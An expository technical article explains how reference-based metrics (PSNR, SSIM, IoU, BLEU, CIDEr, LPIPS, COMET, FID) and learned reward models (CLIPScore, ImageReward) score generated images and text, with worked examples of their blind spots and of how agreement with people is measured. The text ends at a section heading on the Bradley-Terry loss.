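# Learned reward models and reference-based metrics for scoring generated images and text

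## What a score measures and what a reference adds

An automatic evaluation score is a number that a program gives to a generated image or text in place of a person's verdict. The program takes in a prompt or source (a request for a picture, a photograph to caption, a sentence to translate) and one generated output, the candidate. The score should be higher when people would think better of the candidate. Asking people directly is more trustworthy but slow. *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) reported that a human evaluation of machine translation could take weeks or months, while developers wanted to check the effect of changes they made daily. The paper offered its score as an "automated understudy" for the human judges.

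Developers use such scores to report that one system beats another, to select the highest-scoring of many generated candidates, and to train a generator, with the score as a reward that an algorithm adjusts the generator to increase. One score can serve all three purposes. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a model that scores an image against its text prompt, then used it to rank six image generators, pick the best of 64 images, and train a generator. Researchers tend to say "metric" when they report the score and "reward model" when they train on it, though Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that the two do the same task.

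### Two separate questions

Scores differ in whether they need a reference, meaning an output taken as correct or good, with which the program compares the candidate. They also differ in whether their makers fitted them to human judgements. A score can have either property, both or neither, and there are well-known scores of all four kinds.

| | Needs a reference | Needs no reference |
|---|---|---|
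| **Not fitted to human judgements** | PSNR (pixel differences between two images), IoU (overlap of two boxes), BLEU (word sequences that two texts share) | CLIPScore (match between an image and a caption) |
| **Fitted to human judgements** | LPIPS (visual similarity of two images), COMET (translation quality) | ImageReward (human preference among images made from a prompt) |

In symbols, the columns differ by one argument. In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) write a reference-free reward as R(q, r), where q is the user's query and r the response, and a reference-based reward as R(q, gt, r), where gt is the "ground truth", another name for a reference. Image researchers call the same split full-reference and no-reference quality assessment, and translation researchers call reference-free scoring "quality estimation".

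PSNR, IoU and BLEU are hand-written formulas that need no training data. COMET also compares a translation with a reference, but it learns how to do so from data. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, passed the source sentence, the candidate and the reference through a multilingual language model. They trained two versions to predict quality scores from human assessment of past translations, and a third to place the better of two translations closer to the source and the reference. Such a model needs little change to work without a reference. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) explains that the reference-free version of COMET leaves the reference out of the input.

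Metrics labelled "not fitted to human judgements" can still rely on trained networks. CLIPScore uses CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image–caption pairs from the web to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, used CLIP unchanged, without training it on any ratings of captions. ImageReward, by contrast, was trained on about 137,000 comparisons drawn from annotators' rankings of images made for the same prompt.

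LPIPS has features of both learned reward models and reference-based metrics. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) ran two image patches through a network and measured the distance between its internal activations. In the variant that kept the network fixed, they used human judgements only to set a weight for each channel of activations, a total of 1,472 weights for one network. On the outputs of real image-processing algorithms, this fitting raised agreement with people by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points, depending on the network. Most of what LPIPS captures about human vision therefore came from what the network had already learned by classifying photographs.

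Judge models, which are general language or vision-language models prompted to rate or compare candidates, have no fixed place in the table. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran three of them as caption judges in two modes, with prompts that differed only in whether they included captions people had written for the image. A judge model is therefore reference-based only when its user puts references in the prompt. Training it further on human scores would also move it down a row.

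### Three kinds of reference

How much a reference is worth depends on how many other outputs would have been just as good.

Some tasks have a single correct output that can serve as the reference. For image compression, it is the original photograph. For locating a dog in a picture, it is a box drawn by an annotator, and for a sum, it is the answer. Any departure from such a reference is an error, but it can be hard to measure how serious the error is. Blurring a photograph, for example, changes its pixel values little and its appearance a lot, as the LPIPS paper points out. A single right answer can also be written in several ways. Yan and colleagues found judge models rejecting correct mathematical answers because the values were in a different order from the reference or the expression was not simplified.

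For a caption or a translation, the reference is only one good answer among many. Papineni and colleagues give the example of a system that writes the fluent phrase "East Asian economy" when every reference uses "economy of East Asia". BLEU, which looks for shared word sequences, penalises it heavily. To reduce this problem, they collected several references from different translators, but this helps only partly. On a scale from 0 to 1, a human translator scored 0.2571 against two references and 0.3468 against four. A BLEU score of 0.35 therefore doesn't indicate a bad translation, and two BLEU scores are comparable only if they use the same number of references. Hessel and colleagues ask whether captions need references at all, since people judge a caption by looking at the picture and reading the text.

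Open-ended requests, such as those for advice or an essay, often have no existing reference answer, but a stronger model can write one to guide a weaker judge. According to *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), including a reference in the judge's prompt had brought only modest gains because earlier prompts gave little guidance on how to use it. With RefMatch, one of the paper's own prompts, the judge decides which of two candidates is closer to the reference in meaning and style. A reference can also be turned into a checklist. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method that derives criteria for each prompt from an expert's answer or a strong reference, so a candidate can do well without resembling it. Model-written references may carry the stronger model's mistakes and habits of style, and a score based on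 resemblance would reward both.

Human judgments can also depend on a reference. In the LPIPS study, people saw an original image patch and two distorted ones, and chose the distorted patch closer to the original. ImageReward's annotators ranked images by preference, with no original for comparison. Hessel and colleagues note that the raters for Pascal-50S, a set of human choices between captions, saw a reference caption and two candidates but never the photograph. A score that "agrees with people" can therefore match their judgments of similarity or of quality, and it may do well on one and badly on the other.

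### Measuring agreement with people

Suppose people rate four outputs 4, 3, 2 and 1, and a metric gives the same outputs 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.2. The metric puts five of the six pairs in the same order as people do and reverses the pair that people rated 3 and 2.

*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs in the right order: 5/6, or 0.83. *Kendall's tau* subtracts the pairs in the wrong order from those in the right order and divides by the total. With C concordant pairs (same order) and D discordant pairs (opposite order), and no ties,

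tau = (C − D) / (C + D) = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

Tau runs from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for a perfect match. Without ties it is just twice the accuracy minus one, so guessing earns an accuracy of 0.5 and a tau of 0. *Spearman correlation* works on ranks. The people's ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 and the metric's are 1, 3, 2, 4, which gives 0.80. Nothing about the metric differs between 0.83, 0.67 and 0.80, so figures from two studies are comparable only if both used the same statistic. (Papers on captions often multiply tau by 100 as well.)

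All three statistics depend only on order, so none of them would change if the metric had given the worst output 0.01 instead of 0.2. Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line. It also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, so it is sensitive to outliers. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) added one extreme point to a noisy set of made-up scores. Pearson rose to 0.99, while tau was 0.82.

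**Ties.** The formula above doesn't cover pairs of outputs that people rate equally, and such pairs are common. In expert ratings of English–German translations, Deutsch and colleagues counted 53% of pairs as tied, mostly because neither translation contained an error. Researchers have handled ties in at least six ways, and the choice can change which metric scores higher. Take six translations with human scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2. Metric A gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 and gets one of the fifteen pairs wrong. Metric B gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and gets six pairs wrong, because it assigns different scores to the four translations that people rated equally. The versions of tau used from 2010 to 2020 at WMT, the yearly machine translation competition, ignored human ties, so they give B a perfect 1.0 and A 0.78.

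As a fix, Deutsch and colleagues propose a pairwise accuracy that counts a tie as correct when the metric also predicts a tie. It gives A 0.93 and B 0.60. On its own, however, this accuracy penalizes metrics with finely graded scores, because they almost never predict ties. A 2022 version of COMET tied 1.3% of the English–German pairs, compared with 69.6% for a judge based on GPT-4. Deutsch and colleagues therefore add a calibration step that treats nearly equal scores as ties before counting.

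Older results follow varying conventions. Rei and colleagues followed the 2019 WMT rule and counted a tie in the metric as a discordant pair. Hessel and colleagues report different variants of tau for different caption collections.

A metric's tau also depends on the mix of candidates. If many captions in a test set clearly belong to a different image, a metric can get a high tau mostly by scoring those low, even if it can barely rank the decent ones.

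A score can agree with human judgments about individual outputs or about whole generators. *Item-level* agreement (translation researchers say "segment-level") is how closely the score's ordering of single candidates matches people's. One can compute it by pooling every candidate for every prompt, or by comparing only candidates for the same prompt and averaging the results. Pooling gives a metric some credit for telling easy prompts from hard ones, which doesn't help in choosing between two answers to one prompt. *System-level* agreement is how closely the order of the generators, ranked by their average scores over many prompts, matches the order people give them.

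A score can be much more reliable for comparing generators than for comparing individual images. For pairs of images from the same prompt, ImageReward agreed with human preference 65.14% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Yet its average scores ranked six image generators in exactly the same order as people did, for a Spearman correlation of 1.00. Averaging over many prompts explains how both can be true. Suppose generator A is better than generator B on each of 100 prompts, and a score favors A on each prompt with probability 0.65, independently of the others. The score will then favor A on most of the prompts in more than 99% of such tests.

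Averaging removes a score's errors only if they are independent. If a score is biased toward one generator's style, its errors all lean the same way and averaging does not remove them. Papineni and colleagues relied on the same condition when they wrote that BLEU has to match human judgement only over a whole test corpus, because its errors on single sentences cancel out as long as all systems get similar treatment. Six generators are also very few data points. Swapping two neighbours in the ranking would have cut ImageReward's rank correlation from 1.00 to 0.94, and Hessel and colleagues raise a similar concern about a caption test with twelve systems.

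Which level of agreement matters depends on the use. A leaderboard needs system-level agreement. Picking the best of 64 images requires item-level agreement, and so does training, where the reward for each output guides the next adjustment. A metric that works well for leaderboards may therefore be a poor training reward.

A reward model's 65% agreement with human judgments is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with each other. In the ImageReward study, annotators agreed with one another on 65.3% of pairs, and the researchers agreed among themselves on 71.2%. The model agreed with individual annotators on 65.3% of pairs, as often as another annotator did.

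A metric can match people's judgements more often than people match each other's, so the human figure is not a ceiling. If a share p of people choose one image and the rest choose the other, two people picked at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². When four out of five prefer the same image, that probability is 0.68, but a program that always sides with the majority agrees with 0.80 of the judgements. The LPIPS study scored its human raters in this way and got 73.9% on average, which a good enough metric could exceed. The caption audit by Zhang and colleagues has since found that, on two recent test sets with the lowest-rated captions excluded, three judge models with access to references predicted people's ratings better than other people's ratings did.

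## How scores that compare with a reference are computed

A reference-based metric measures how far apart two images, boxes or texts are. The oldest metrics use arithmetic on pixels, areas or words, while newer ones compare activations inside a neural network. Each metric does not register some kinds of difference and penalizes others that are harmless. For most of these metrics, the formula shows which differences are missed and which are wrongly penalized.

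### Pixels

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) starts from the mean squared error (MSE). A program subtracts each pixel of the reference from the same pixel of the candidate, squares the differences and averages them. Then

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(L² / MSE)

where L is the largest possible pixel value, 255 in an 8-bit image. The result is in decibels (dB). It is 0 for a white image compared with a black one, rises by about 3 dB each time the MSE halves, and is infinite for identical images.

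Making every pixel of a photograph 10 levels brighter gives a squared difference of 100 at each pixel, so the MSE is 100 and the PSNR is 10 · log₁₀(65,025 / 100) = 28.1 dB. Few viewers would mind this change, but a blur that wipes out the fine detail can also have an MSE of 100, and therefore the same PSNR.

Mean squared error (MSE) measures the error at each pixel separately, without regard to its position. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, point out that shuffling the pixels of both images in the same way leaves the MSE unchanged, although the location of an error matters a great deal to a viewer. Squaring also discards the sign of each error. Wang and Bovik made two versions of one picture, adding a constant to every pixel in the first and randomly adding or subtracting the same constant at each pixel in the second. Both versions had an MSE of 400, but the first was only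 brighter, while the second was full of noise.

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares small patches instead of single pixels. Its premise is that human vision picks out the structure of objects and largely discounts changes in lighting. Take a patch from the same place in both images, with mean brightnesses m₁ and m₂, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and covariance s₁₂ (how far the pixel values rise and fall together). SSIM is the product of three terms:

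luminance = 2·m₁·m₂ / (m₁² + m₂²)

contrast = 2·s₁·s₂ / (s₁² + s₂²)

structure = s₁₂ / (s₁·s₂)

The full formula also adds a small constant to the top and bottom of each fraction to keep it stable in flat or dark patches. The structure term is the correlation between the two patches and can be negative, so SSIM ranges from −1 to 1, with 1 for identical patches. A program slides the window across the image one pixel at a time and usually averages the scores.

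For a patch with mean 100 and variance 200, brightening by 10 levels changes only the luminance term of SSIM, which becomes 22,000 / 22,100, or 0.995. If a blur instead removes fine detail that makes up half of the variance, the MSE is also 100, but the contrast term falls to 0.94 and the structure term to 0.71, which makes the SSIM 0.67.

SSIM also accounts for how texture hides noise. Adding random noise with a variance of 100 lowers the SSIM score of a smooth patch with a variance of 50 to 0.50, but lowers the score of a heavily textured patch with a variance of 2,000 only to 0.98. The MSE is 100 in both cases.

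Wang and Bovik distorted a photograph of Einstein in several ways, adjusting most of the distortions to give nearly the same MSE. The PSNR column below is calculated from their MSE values.

| Distortion | MSE | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | CW-SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness shift | 309 | 23.2 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| Contrast stretch | 306 | 23.3 | 0.928 | 0.938 |
| Blur | 308 | 23.2 | 0.641 | 0.603 |
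| JPEG compression | 309 | 23.2 | 0.580 | 0.633 |
| Slight rotation | 590 | 20.4 | 0.549 | 0.917 |
| Slight shift to the right | 871 | 18.7 | 0.404 | 0.933 |

SSIM separates the first two distortions from the next two, and PSNR can't. Both fail on the last two rows, where the picture looks almost as good as the original but scores worse than the blurred one. SSIM compares each patch with the patch at the same coordinates in the reference, so moving the whole picture slightly misaligns the edges. The last column shows scores from complex wavelet SSIM, a variant that compares local wave patterns. A small shift changes the phase of neighboring waves by about the same amount, and the formula ignores phase changes that they all share.

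PSNR and SSIM both compare an image with a single reference, so other good answers get lower scores. If a program fills in the missing grass of a damaged photograph with convincing blades in slightly different places from the original, both scores drop.

### Boxes

The usual metric for a box drawn around an object is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the box shares with the reference box divided by the total area the two cover. It runs from 0 to 1. Two 10 by 10 boxes, one shifted sideways by 5, share an area of 50 and cover 150, so their IoU is 1/3.

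Rezatofighi, Tsoi and colleagues (2019) argue in *Generalized Intersection over Union* that errors in a box's corner coordinates are a poor guide to its overlap with the target. For example, if the left and right edges of a predicted box are each 2 units away from those of a 10 by 10 target, the total coordinate error is 4. The IoU, however, is 0.67 if both edges are shifted to the right, 0.60 if both are shifted inward, and 0.71 if both are shifted outward.

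IoU depends only on proportions, so doubling the size of both boxes and the distance between them doesn't change it. The same error in pixels therefore lowers IoU more for small objects. A sideways shift of 2 pixels, which a human annotator could easily make, lowers IoU to 0.67 for a box 10 pixels wide and to 0.96 for one 100 pixels wide.

Detection benchmarks usually turn the IoU into a hit or a miss. *Alpha-IoU* (2021) describes the two common conventions. AP50 counts a box as correct if its IoU is above 0.5, and mAP50:95 averages the results over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The boxes with an IoU of 1/3 fail all ten, and a box at 0.72 passes five.

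All boxes that miss the target score 0, whether they miss by a pixel or by the width of the image. Rezatofighi and colleagues were concerned with this plateau because a program that learns by raising its IoU gets no hint there about which way to move. Their generalized IoU (GIoU) subtracts a penalty for empty space. With U the area the two boxes cover and C the area of the smallest box that encloses both, the formula in *Generalized Intersection over Union* is

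GIoU = IoU − (C − U) / C

Generalized intersection over union (GIoU) runs from −1 to 1. Two 10 by 10 boxes that touch side by side have a GIoU of 0. With a gap of 5 between them, the smallest box that encloses both has an area of 250, of which 50 is empty, so the GIoU is −50/250, or −0.2. With a gap of 80, it is −0.8.

GIoU can score overlapping boxes lower than boxes that only touch. Shifting one box by 5 both sideways and upward leaves the two overlapping with an IoU of 0.14, but the empty corners of the enclosing box lower the GIoU to −0.08.

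IoU also doesn't show where the overlap lies, as *Intersection over Union with smoothing for bounding box regression* (2023) notes. A 5 by 10 strip inside a 10 by 10 target scores 0.5 whether it covers the left half, the right half or the middle. If the target is a dog, the strip may contain the head or the tail. GIoU doesn't help here, because the enclosing box is the target itself and the penalty is zero. *Distance-IoU Loss* (2019) makes this objection and uses a different penalty, the squared distance between the centers of the boxes divided by the squared diagonal of the enclosing box. With this penalty, the centered strip still scores 0.5, but the strip on the left scores 0.47. None of the three formulas measures whether the box contains the part of the object that matters.

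### Shared words

Text has no coordinates to line up, so BLEU counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each length n, it computes a precision pₙ, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference. With n-grams up to length N and equal weights,

BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_N)^(1/N)

The result lies between 0 and 1, though many papers multiply it by 100.

BLEU limits the scores of candidates that repeat words or are too short. It counts an n-gram at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, which is called clipping. With several references, the limit is the highest count in any of them. Against the reference "the cat is on the mat", a candidate that repeats "the" six times therefore has a one-word precision of 2/6 instead of 6/6. The candidate "the cat" has perfect one-word precision but is much shorter than the reference, so BLEU multiplies its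 score by a brevity penalty, BP. BP is 1 for a candidate longer than the reference and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where c is the candidate's length and r is the reference's. For "the cat", BP is exp(1 − 6/2), or about 0.14.

Here are four candidates for the same reference, with n-grams up to length 2. The last column belongs to ROUGE.

| Candidate | Words matched | Word pairs matched | BLEU | ROUGE-1 recall |
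|---|---|---|---|---|
| the cat sat on the mat | 5/6 | 3/5 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| the cat is not on the mat | 6/7 | 4/6 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| the mat is on the cat | 6/6 | 4/5 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| a cat lies across the rug | 2/6 | 0/5 | 0 | 0.33 |

The two sentences that contradict the reference get the highest BLEU scores, and a fair paraphrase gets zero. BLEU gives "not" the same weight as any other word, accounts for word order only within short runs of words, and doesn't count synonyms as matches.

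Exact matching can still catch a factual error when the reference contains the fact. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim et al., 2025) shows two answers to a request for the world population in 2000. The answer that agrees with the reference's figure of 6.1 billion scores 0.18, and the one that gives 6.955 billion scores 0.10. The gap is due partly to the matching number and partly to matching headings. Even the better answer scores low, because there are many more ways to word the same content in a longer text.

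BLEU usually counts matching runs of up to four words, which causes trouble on single sentences. "The cat sat on the mat" shares no four-word run with the reference, so p₄ is 0 and so is the whole product. This rarely matters over a whole test set, because BLEU adds up the counts from all sentences before dividing. For single sentences, programmers use smoothing, and *TensorBLEU* (Filipek, 2025) lists several standard methods. Replacing the zero count with 0.1 gives "The cat sat on the mat" a score of 0.25, while adding 1 to the top and bottom of every fraction for runs longer than one word gives it 0.49.

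BLEU also depends on how a program splits text into words. If it leaves the full stop attached, "mat." doesn't match "mat". *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) found that scores for the same translations differed by up to 1.8 points on the 100-point scale between common configurations, mainly because researchers had processed the references differently. Post's tool, SacreBLEU, applies one fixed procedure to the references so that scores from different papers are comparable. Filipek's program counts runs of token IDs, the integers that language models use for pieces of words, instead of runs of words. This is fast enough for use during training, but the scores can't be compared with those from a model that splits text differently.

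ROUGE instead measures recall, or how much of the reference appears in the candidate. It was originally used to compare summaries with ones that people had written, and *ROUGE* (2004) defines four variants. ROUGE-N, shown in the table, counts matching n-grams. It gives the sentence with "not" a score of 1 because that sentence contains every word of the reference. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. It lowers the score of "the mat is on the cat" to 4/6 but still gives the negated sentence 1. Recall alone favors long texts because it doesn't penalize padding, so many implementations combine it with precision.

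Some words in an image caption are more informative about the picture than others, so *CIDEr* (Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, 2014) gives rarer n-grams more weight. It first reduces every word to its stem, so that "fishes" and "fishing" both become "fish". Each n-gram's weight is its frequency in the caption times log(number of images / number of images whose references contain it). CIDEr then takes the cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for nothing in common) between the candidate's list of weights and each reference's list, and averages over the references and over n-gram lengths one to four. In this form, the score runs from 0 to 1.

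Suppose a test set has 1,000 images. The word "a" occurs in the references for all of them, "standing" in those for 100, and "eagle" in those for 5. The rarity weights are 0, 2.3 and 5.3. Against a reference with all three words, a caption that shares only "a" and "eagle" gets a single-word similarity of 0.92, and one that shares only "a" and "standing" gets 0.40. Both captions would score differently in a collection of bird photographs, because "eagle" would no longer be rare.

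CIDEr gives higher scores to more typical captions. Vedantam and colleagues acknowledge that "what humans like often does not correspond to what is human-like." In one of their examples, most people described a photograph as showing a cow in a field, but one person wrote that a furry animal with horns roams on the range. If five such captions are the references and a program outputs the unusual one word for word, BLEU gives it a perfect 1, because every n-gram occurs in some reference. CIDEr averages the caption's scores against each reference, and the caption gets a perfect score against one but very low scores against the other four.

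SPICE compares scene graphs instead of word sequences. As Hessel and colleagues describe it, a parser turns the references into a scene graph, which lists objects, their attributes and the relations between them, and the score measures how similar the candidate's graph is. The reference "A cat on a mat" yields three items: cat, mat, and cat-on-mat. The candidate "A black cat on a mat" yields the same three plus the attribute black. Three of the candidate's four items are in the reference, so precision is 0.75, and all three of the reference's items are in the candidate, so recall is 1. The SPICE score is the harmonic mean of the two, 0.86, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rearranged wording or bad grammar doesn't lower the score if the parser still extracts the same items. A true detail that no reference mentions, such as the cat's color, does lower it.

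### Learned features

LPIPS applies the subtraction behind PSNR to a network's activations instead of to pixels. At each layer and each position in the image, the network produces a list of activations, one per channel. The program scales each list to length 1, subtracts one image's list from the other's, multiplies each channel's difference by a weight, and adds up the squares. It averages these sums over positions and adds the averages from all layers:

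d = Σ over layers [ average over positions of ‖w · (a − b)‖² ]

Here a and b are the two scaled lists and w holds the weights. LPIPS is a distance, so 0 means no difference between the activations and lower is better. With all weights set to 1, the squared difference between a and b is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. A position where the similarity is 0.99 contributes 0.02, and one where it is 0.80 contributes 0.40.

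Zhang and colleagues fit the weights to human choices using about 151,000 of their patch comparisons, each judged by two people. For each comparison, they computed the distance from the original to each distorted patch, and a small second network predicted the human choice from the two distances. Training adjusted the weights to improve this prediction. They also tried training the whole image network, which did better on the kinds of distortion in the training data but worse on the output of real image-processing programs.

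LPIPS scales the activations at each position to length 1, so multiplying them all by the same amount doesn't change the distance. Other blind spots are harder to derive because they depend on what the network learned. Zhang and colleagues looked for them by finding pairs of images for which a network's features and SSIM gave conflicting results. The pairs that were far apart by the features but close by SSIM generally contained blur, while noise with a repeating pattern counted for less in the features than in SSIM. LPIPS compares images position by position, so a large enough shift raises the distance. It also counts legitimate alternatives as errors. If a program colors an old photograph of a blue car red, LPIPS measures the difference from blue, however natural the red looks.

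BERTScore compares words using vectors from a neural network, much as LPIPS compares image patches. A language model turns each word of both texts into a vector that reflects its context. Each candidate word is matched with the most similar reference word by cosine similarity, and the average of these similarities is the precision. Matching each reference word with its most similar candidate word gives the recall in the same way, and the usual score is the harmonic mean of the two. If the best matches average 0.85 for the words of the candidate "a cat lies across the rug" and 0.83 for the words of the reference, the score is 0.84, whereas BLEU gave 0. Scores can theoretically range from −1 to 1, but in practice they fall in a narrow band near the top, so users often rescale them.

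A score that tolerates synonyms can also miss errors. If the reference is "the cat is on the mat" and the output is "the cat is not on the mat", every word of the reference still has a close match, and only the extra "not" lacks one. A wrong word of the right kind, such as "Tuesday" for "Wednesday", may have a vector very close to that of the correct word. The score can also be too low for a correct summary that says in three words what the reference says in ten, because several reference words have no close match.

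COMET goes further and learns the comparison itself from human ratings, as does BLEURT, which takes in the reference and the candidate but not the source sentence. In the regression versions, training minimizes the average of

(predicted score − human score)²

If people rated a translation 0.4 and the model outputs 0.7, the squared error is 0.09, and training adjusts the network slightly toward a lower output. The model's scores use the same scale as the ratings it was trained on, so their range can differ between versions.

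The version of COMET that Rei and colleagues trained on pairs of translations measures the distances from the candidate's vector to the reference's and to the source's, takes their harmonic mean h, and reports 1 / (1 + h). For example, distances of 0.5 and 1.0 give h = 0.67 and a score of 0.60. The score is 1 when either distance is zero, so a candidate whose vector was identical to the source's would get the top score whatever the reference was.

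To find out which differences a regression metric ignores, one has to change one thing at a time in a translation and watch the score, because no formula shows them. The results may differ between languages or between versions of the same metric. Given enough rated examples, a metric could learn that "not" reverses a meaning and that a rug is much like a mat. It could also learn to favor a fluent style if fluent translations tended to get high ratings.

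### Sets of images

All the metrics above pair one candidate with its own reference or references. A prompt such as "a dog on a beach" has no particular photograph as its correct answer, but one can still ask whether a generator's images resemble real photographs as a group. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) does this. A program runs a large set of real images and a large set of generated ones through Inception, an image-classification network, and records 2,048 features for each image. It then summarizes each set by the mean m of its features and their covariance matrix S, a table of how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The distance is

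FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + trace(S₁ + S₂ − 2·(S₁S₂)^½)

where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, this reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If the feature has mean 5 and standard deviation 2 in the real images, and mean 6 and standard deviation 1 in the generated ones, the FID is 1 + 1 = 2. Zero means that the two summaries are identical, and there is no upper limit.

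FID can't score a single image, because one image has no spread. Small sets give unreliable scores, because a covariance matrix for 2,048 features has over two million distinct entries to estimate. Researchers often use tens of thousands of images.

FID ignores prompts, so swapping the images generated for "a dog on a beach" and "a red bus" doesn't change the value. A generator that had memorized the real images and reproduced them would get a nearly perfect score. A few grotesque failures among 50,000 images barely change the averages. But a set of excellent images gets a poor FID if its subjects or style differ from those of the reference set, for instance if the generator produces watercolors and the reference set contains photographs.

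## How reference-free scores are built and trained on human choices

CLIPScore uses an existing network to compare the candidate with its prompt or source. ImageReward and its successors also start from an existing network, but then train it on people's choices between candidates.

### CLIPScore

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, which turn their inputs into vectors (lists of numbers) of the same length. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes training both networks from scratch on 400 million image–caption pairs by a method called contrastive training. As *Fine-Grained Classification* (2025) explains, the program takes a batch of N pairs and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption. Training then raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N wrong pairings.

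In a batch of three image-caption pairs, an image might have a cosine of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.25 with each of the other two. CLIP multiplies these cosines by a learned factor, about 100 in the released models, and converts them into probabilities that add up to 1. The right caption gets 1 / (1 + 2e⁻⁵), or 0.987. The loss is minus the logarithm of the right match's probability, averaged over matching each image to a caption and each caption to an image. A gap of 0.05 gives the right caption nearly all the probability, so the loss can be low even when the cosines of true pairs are far from 1.

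CLIPScore is the cosine between the vector c of a caption and the vector v of an image, stretched to a more familiar range:

CLIPScore = 2.5 · max(cos(c, v), 0)

Hessel and colleagues never observed a negative cosine, and their values generally ran from about 0 to 0.4, so multiplying by 2.5 spreads the scores over most of the range from 0 to 1 without changing the order of the candidates. They also put "A photo depicts" before each caption, which slightly improved agreement with human ratings.

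If reference captions exist, RefCLIPScore can use them. The program passes each reference through the same text network and finds the highest cosine between the candidate and any reference. RefCLIPScore is the harmonic mean of that cosine and CLIPScore. For example, a caption with a cosine of 0.30 to the image has a CLIPScore of 0.75. If its cosine to the closest reference is 0.85, its RefCLIPScore is 2 · 0.75 · 0.85 / (0.75 + 0.85), or about 0.80. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two numbers, so a caption that resembles a reference but doesn't fit the picture still scores low.

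Papers on image generation often use the name "CLIP score" for a slightly different measure. *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) reports the plain cosine times 100, from a larger version of CLIP than the one Hessel and colleagues used, so a cosine of 0.30 becomes a score of 30 instead of 0.75. Converting the scale isn't enough to make scores comparable, because different versions of CLIP give different cosines for the same pair, as *Moonworks Lunara Aesthetic Dataset* (2026) points out. The dataset's images and captions have a mean cosine of 0.317 with the version that Hessel and colleagues used, which would be a CLIPScore of 0.79.

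### Why a match isn't the same as quality

Hessel and colleagues designed CLIPScore for captions, where the image is fixed and the text varies. In image generation, the prompt is fixed and the task is to choose the best of several images. These images may all match the prompt and still differ greatly in quality.

CLIP learned to work out which caption belongs to which image, and a blurred dog with five legs still belongs to "a dog". *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025) argues that the score can even count richness against an image. The paper approximates the CLIP score as

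shared information / √(information in the text · information in the image)

Suppose a prompt contains 4 units of information. A plain image that shows only those 4 units scores 4 / √(4 · 4) = 1. An image that shows the same 4 units plus 12 units of texture, light and atmosphere scores 4 / √(4 · 16) = 0.5, although many people would prefer it. The formula is an idealization, and real cosines never come near 1, but it gives a reason to expect these scores to favor plain, literal pictures. Similarly, when scoring captions, CLIPScore usually favored literal descriptions over comments that people found more engaging.

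CLIPScore can miss a loss of quality. In *Exposing Blindspots*, a 2025 study of cultural bias in image generators, models edited the same pictures five times in a row. The average human quality score fell by 44.2%, while the average CLIPScore rose slightly, from 3.0 to 3.2 on the study's scale.

CLIP can also be inaccurate at measuring how well an image and text match. *RA-ClipScore* (2026) suggests two reasons. First, CLIP compresses each image into a single vector, which can hold little information about what is in each part of the image. Second, captions compete with each other during training, so the most prominent attribute of an image may suppress others that are equally true of it.

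### ImageReward's data

Xu and colleagues collected human choices to cover what CLIP leaves out. They started with DiffusionDB, a public collection of 1.8 million prompts people had written for an image generator. To avoid selecting many near-duplicates, they linked each prompt to its 150 nearest neighbors in meaning and repeatedly picked prompts whose neighbors they had not yet selected. This gave 10,000 prompts, each with four to nine images.

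A professional annotation company supplied the annotators, who studied written instructions and took a test before they were hired. For each prompt, they rated every image from 1 to 7 for its match with the text, its fidelity (realism, beauty and freedom from errors such as extra limbs) and its overall quality. They then ranked the images by dragging them into five slots. Each slot could hold up to two images, which counted as tied if they shared a slot.

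Ranking four images without ties yields six pairs. Nine images make 36 pairs, but with only five slots in the ranking, four of those pairs must be ties, which leaves 32. After two months, Xu and colleagues had valid annotations for 8,878 prompts and 136,892 pairs, or about 15 per prompt.

For most tasks, the annotators' instructions put fidelity and harmlessness above the match with the text. A well-drawn image that left out a detail from the prompt would usually rank above one that showed everything but gave a man three legs. A model trained on these rankings learns the priorities in the instructions along with the annotators' taste.

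### ImageReward's network

ImageReward starts from BLIP, another network trained on images and captions. CLIP processes image and text separately and compares them only at the end, whereas BLIP's text network can use the image features while processing the prompt. Xu and colleagues added a small network on top that turns the combined features into a single score. They trained on the rankings and did not use the separate 1-to-7 ratings as targets.

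The starting network mattered more than the amount of training data. With 8,000 training prompts, a CLIP-based version predicted 62.98% of the held-out choices. The BLIP-based version reached 63.07% with only 1,000 prompts and 65.14% with 8,000.

A large network can memorize a dataset of this size, and Xu and colleagues found that ImageReward quickly overfitted, meaning it kept improving on the training pairs while getting worse on new ones. They therefore froze some of BLIP's layers so that training couldn't change them. They got the best accuracy by freezing 70% of the layers and using a small learning rate.

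### The Bradley-Terry loss

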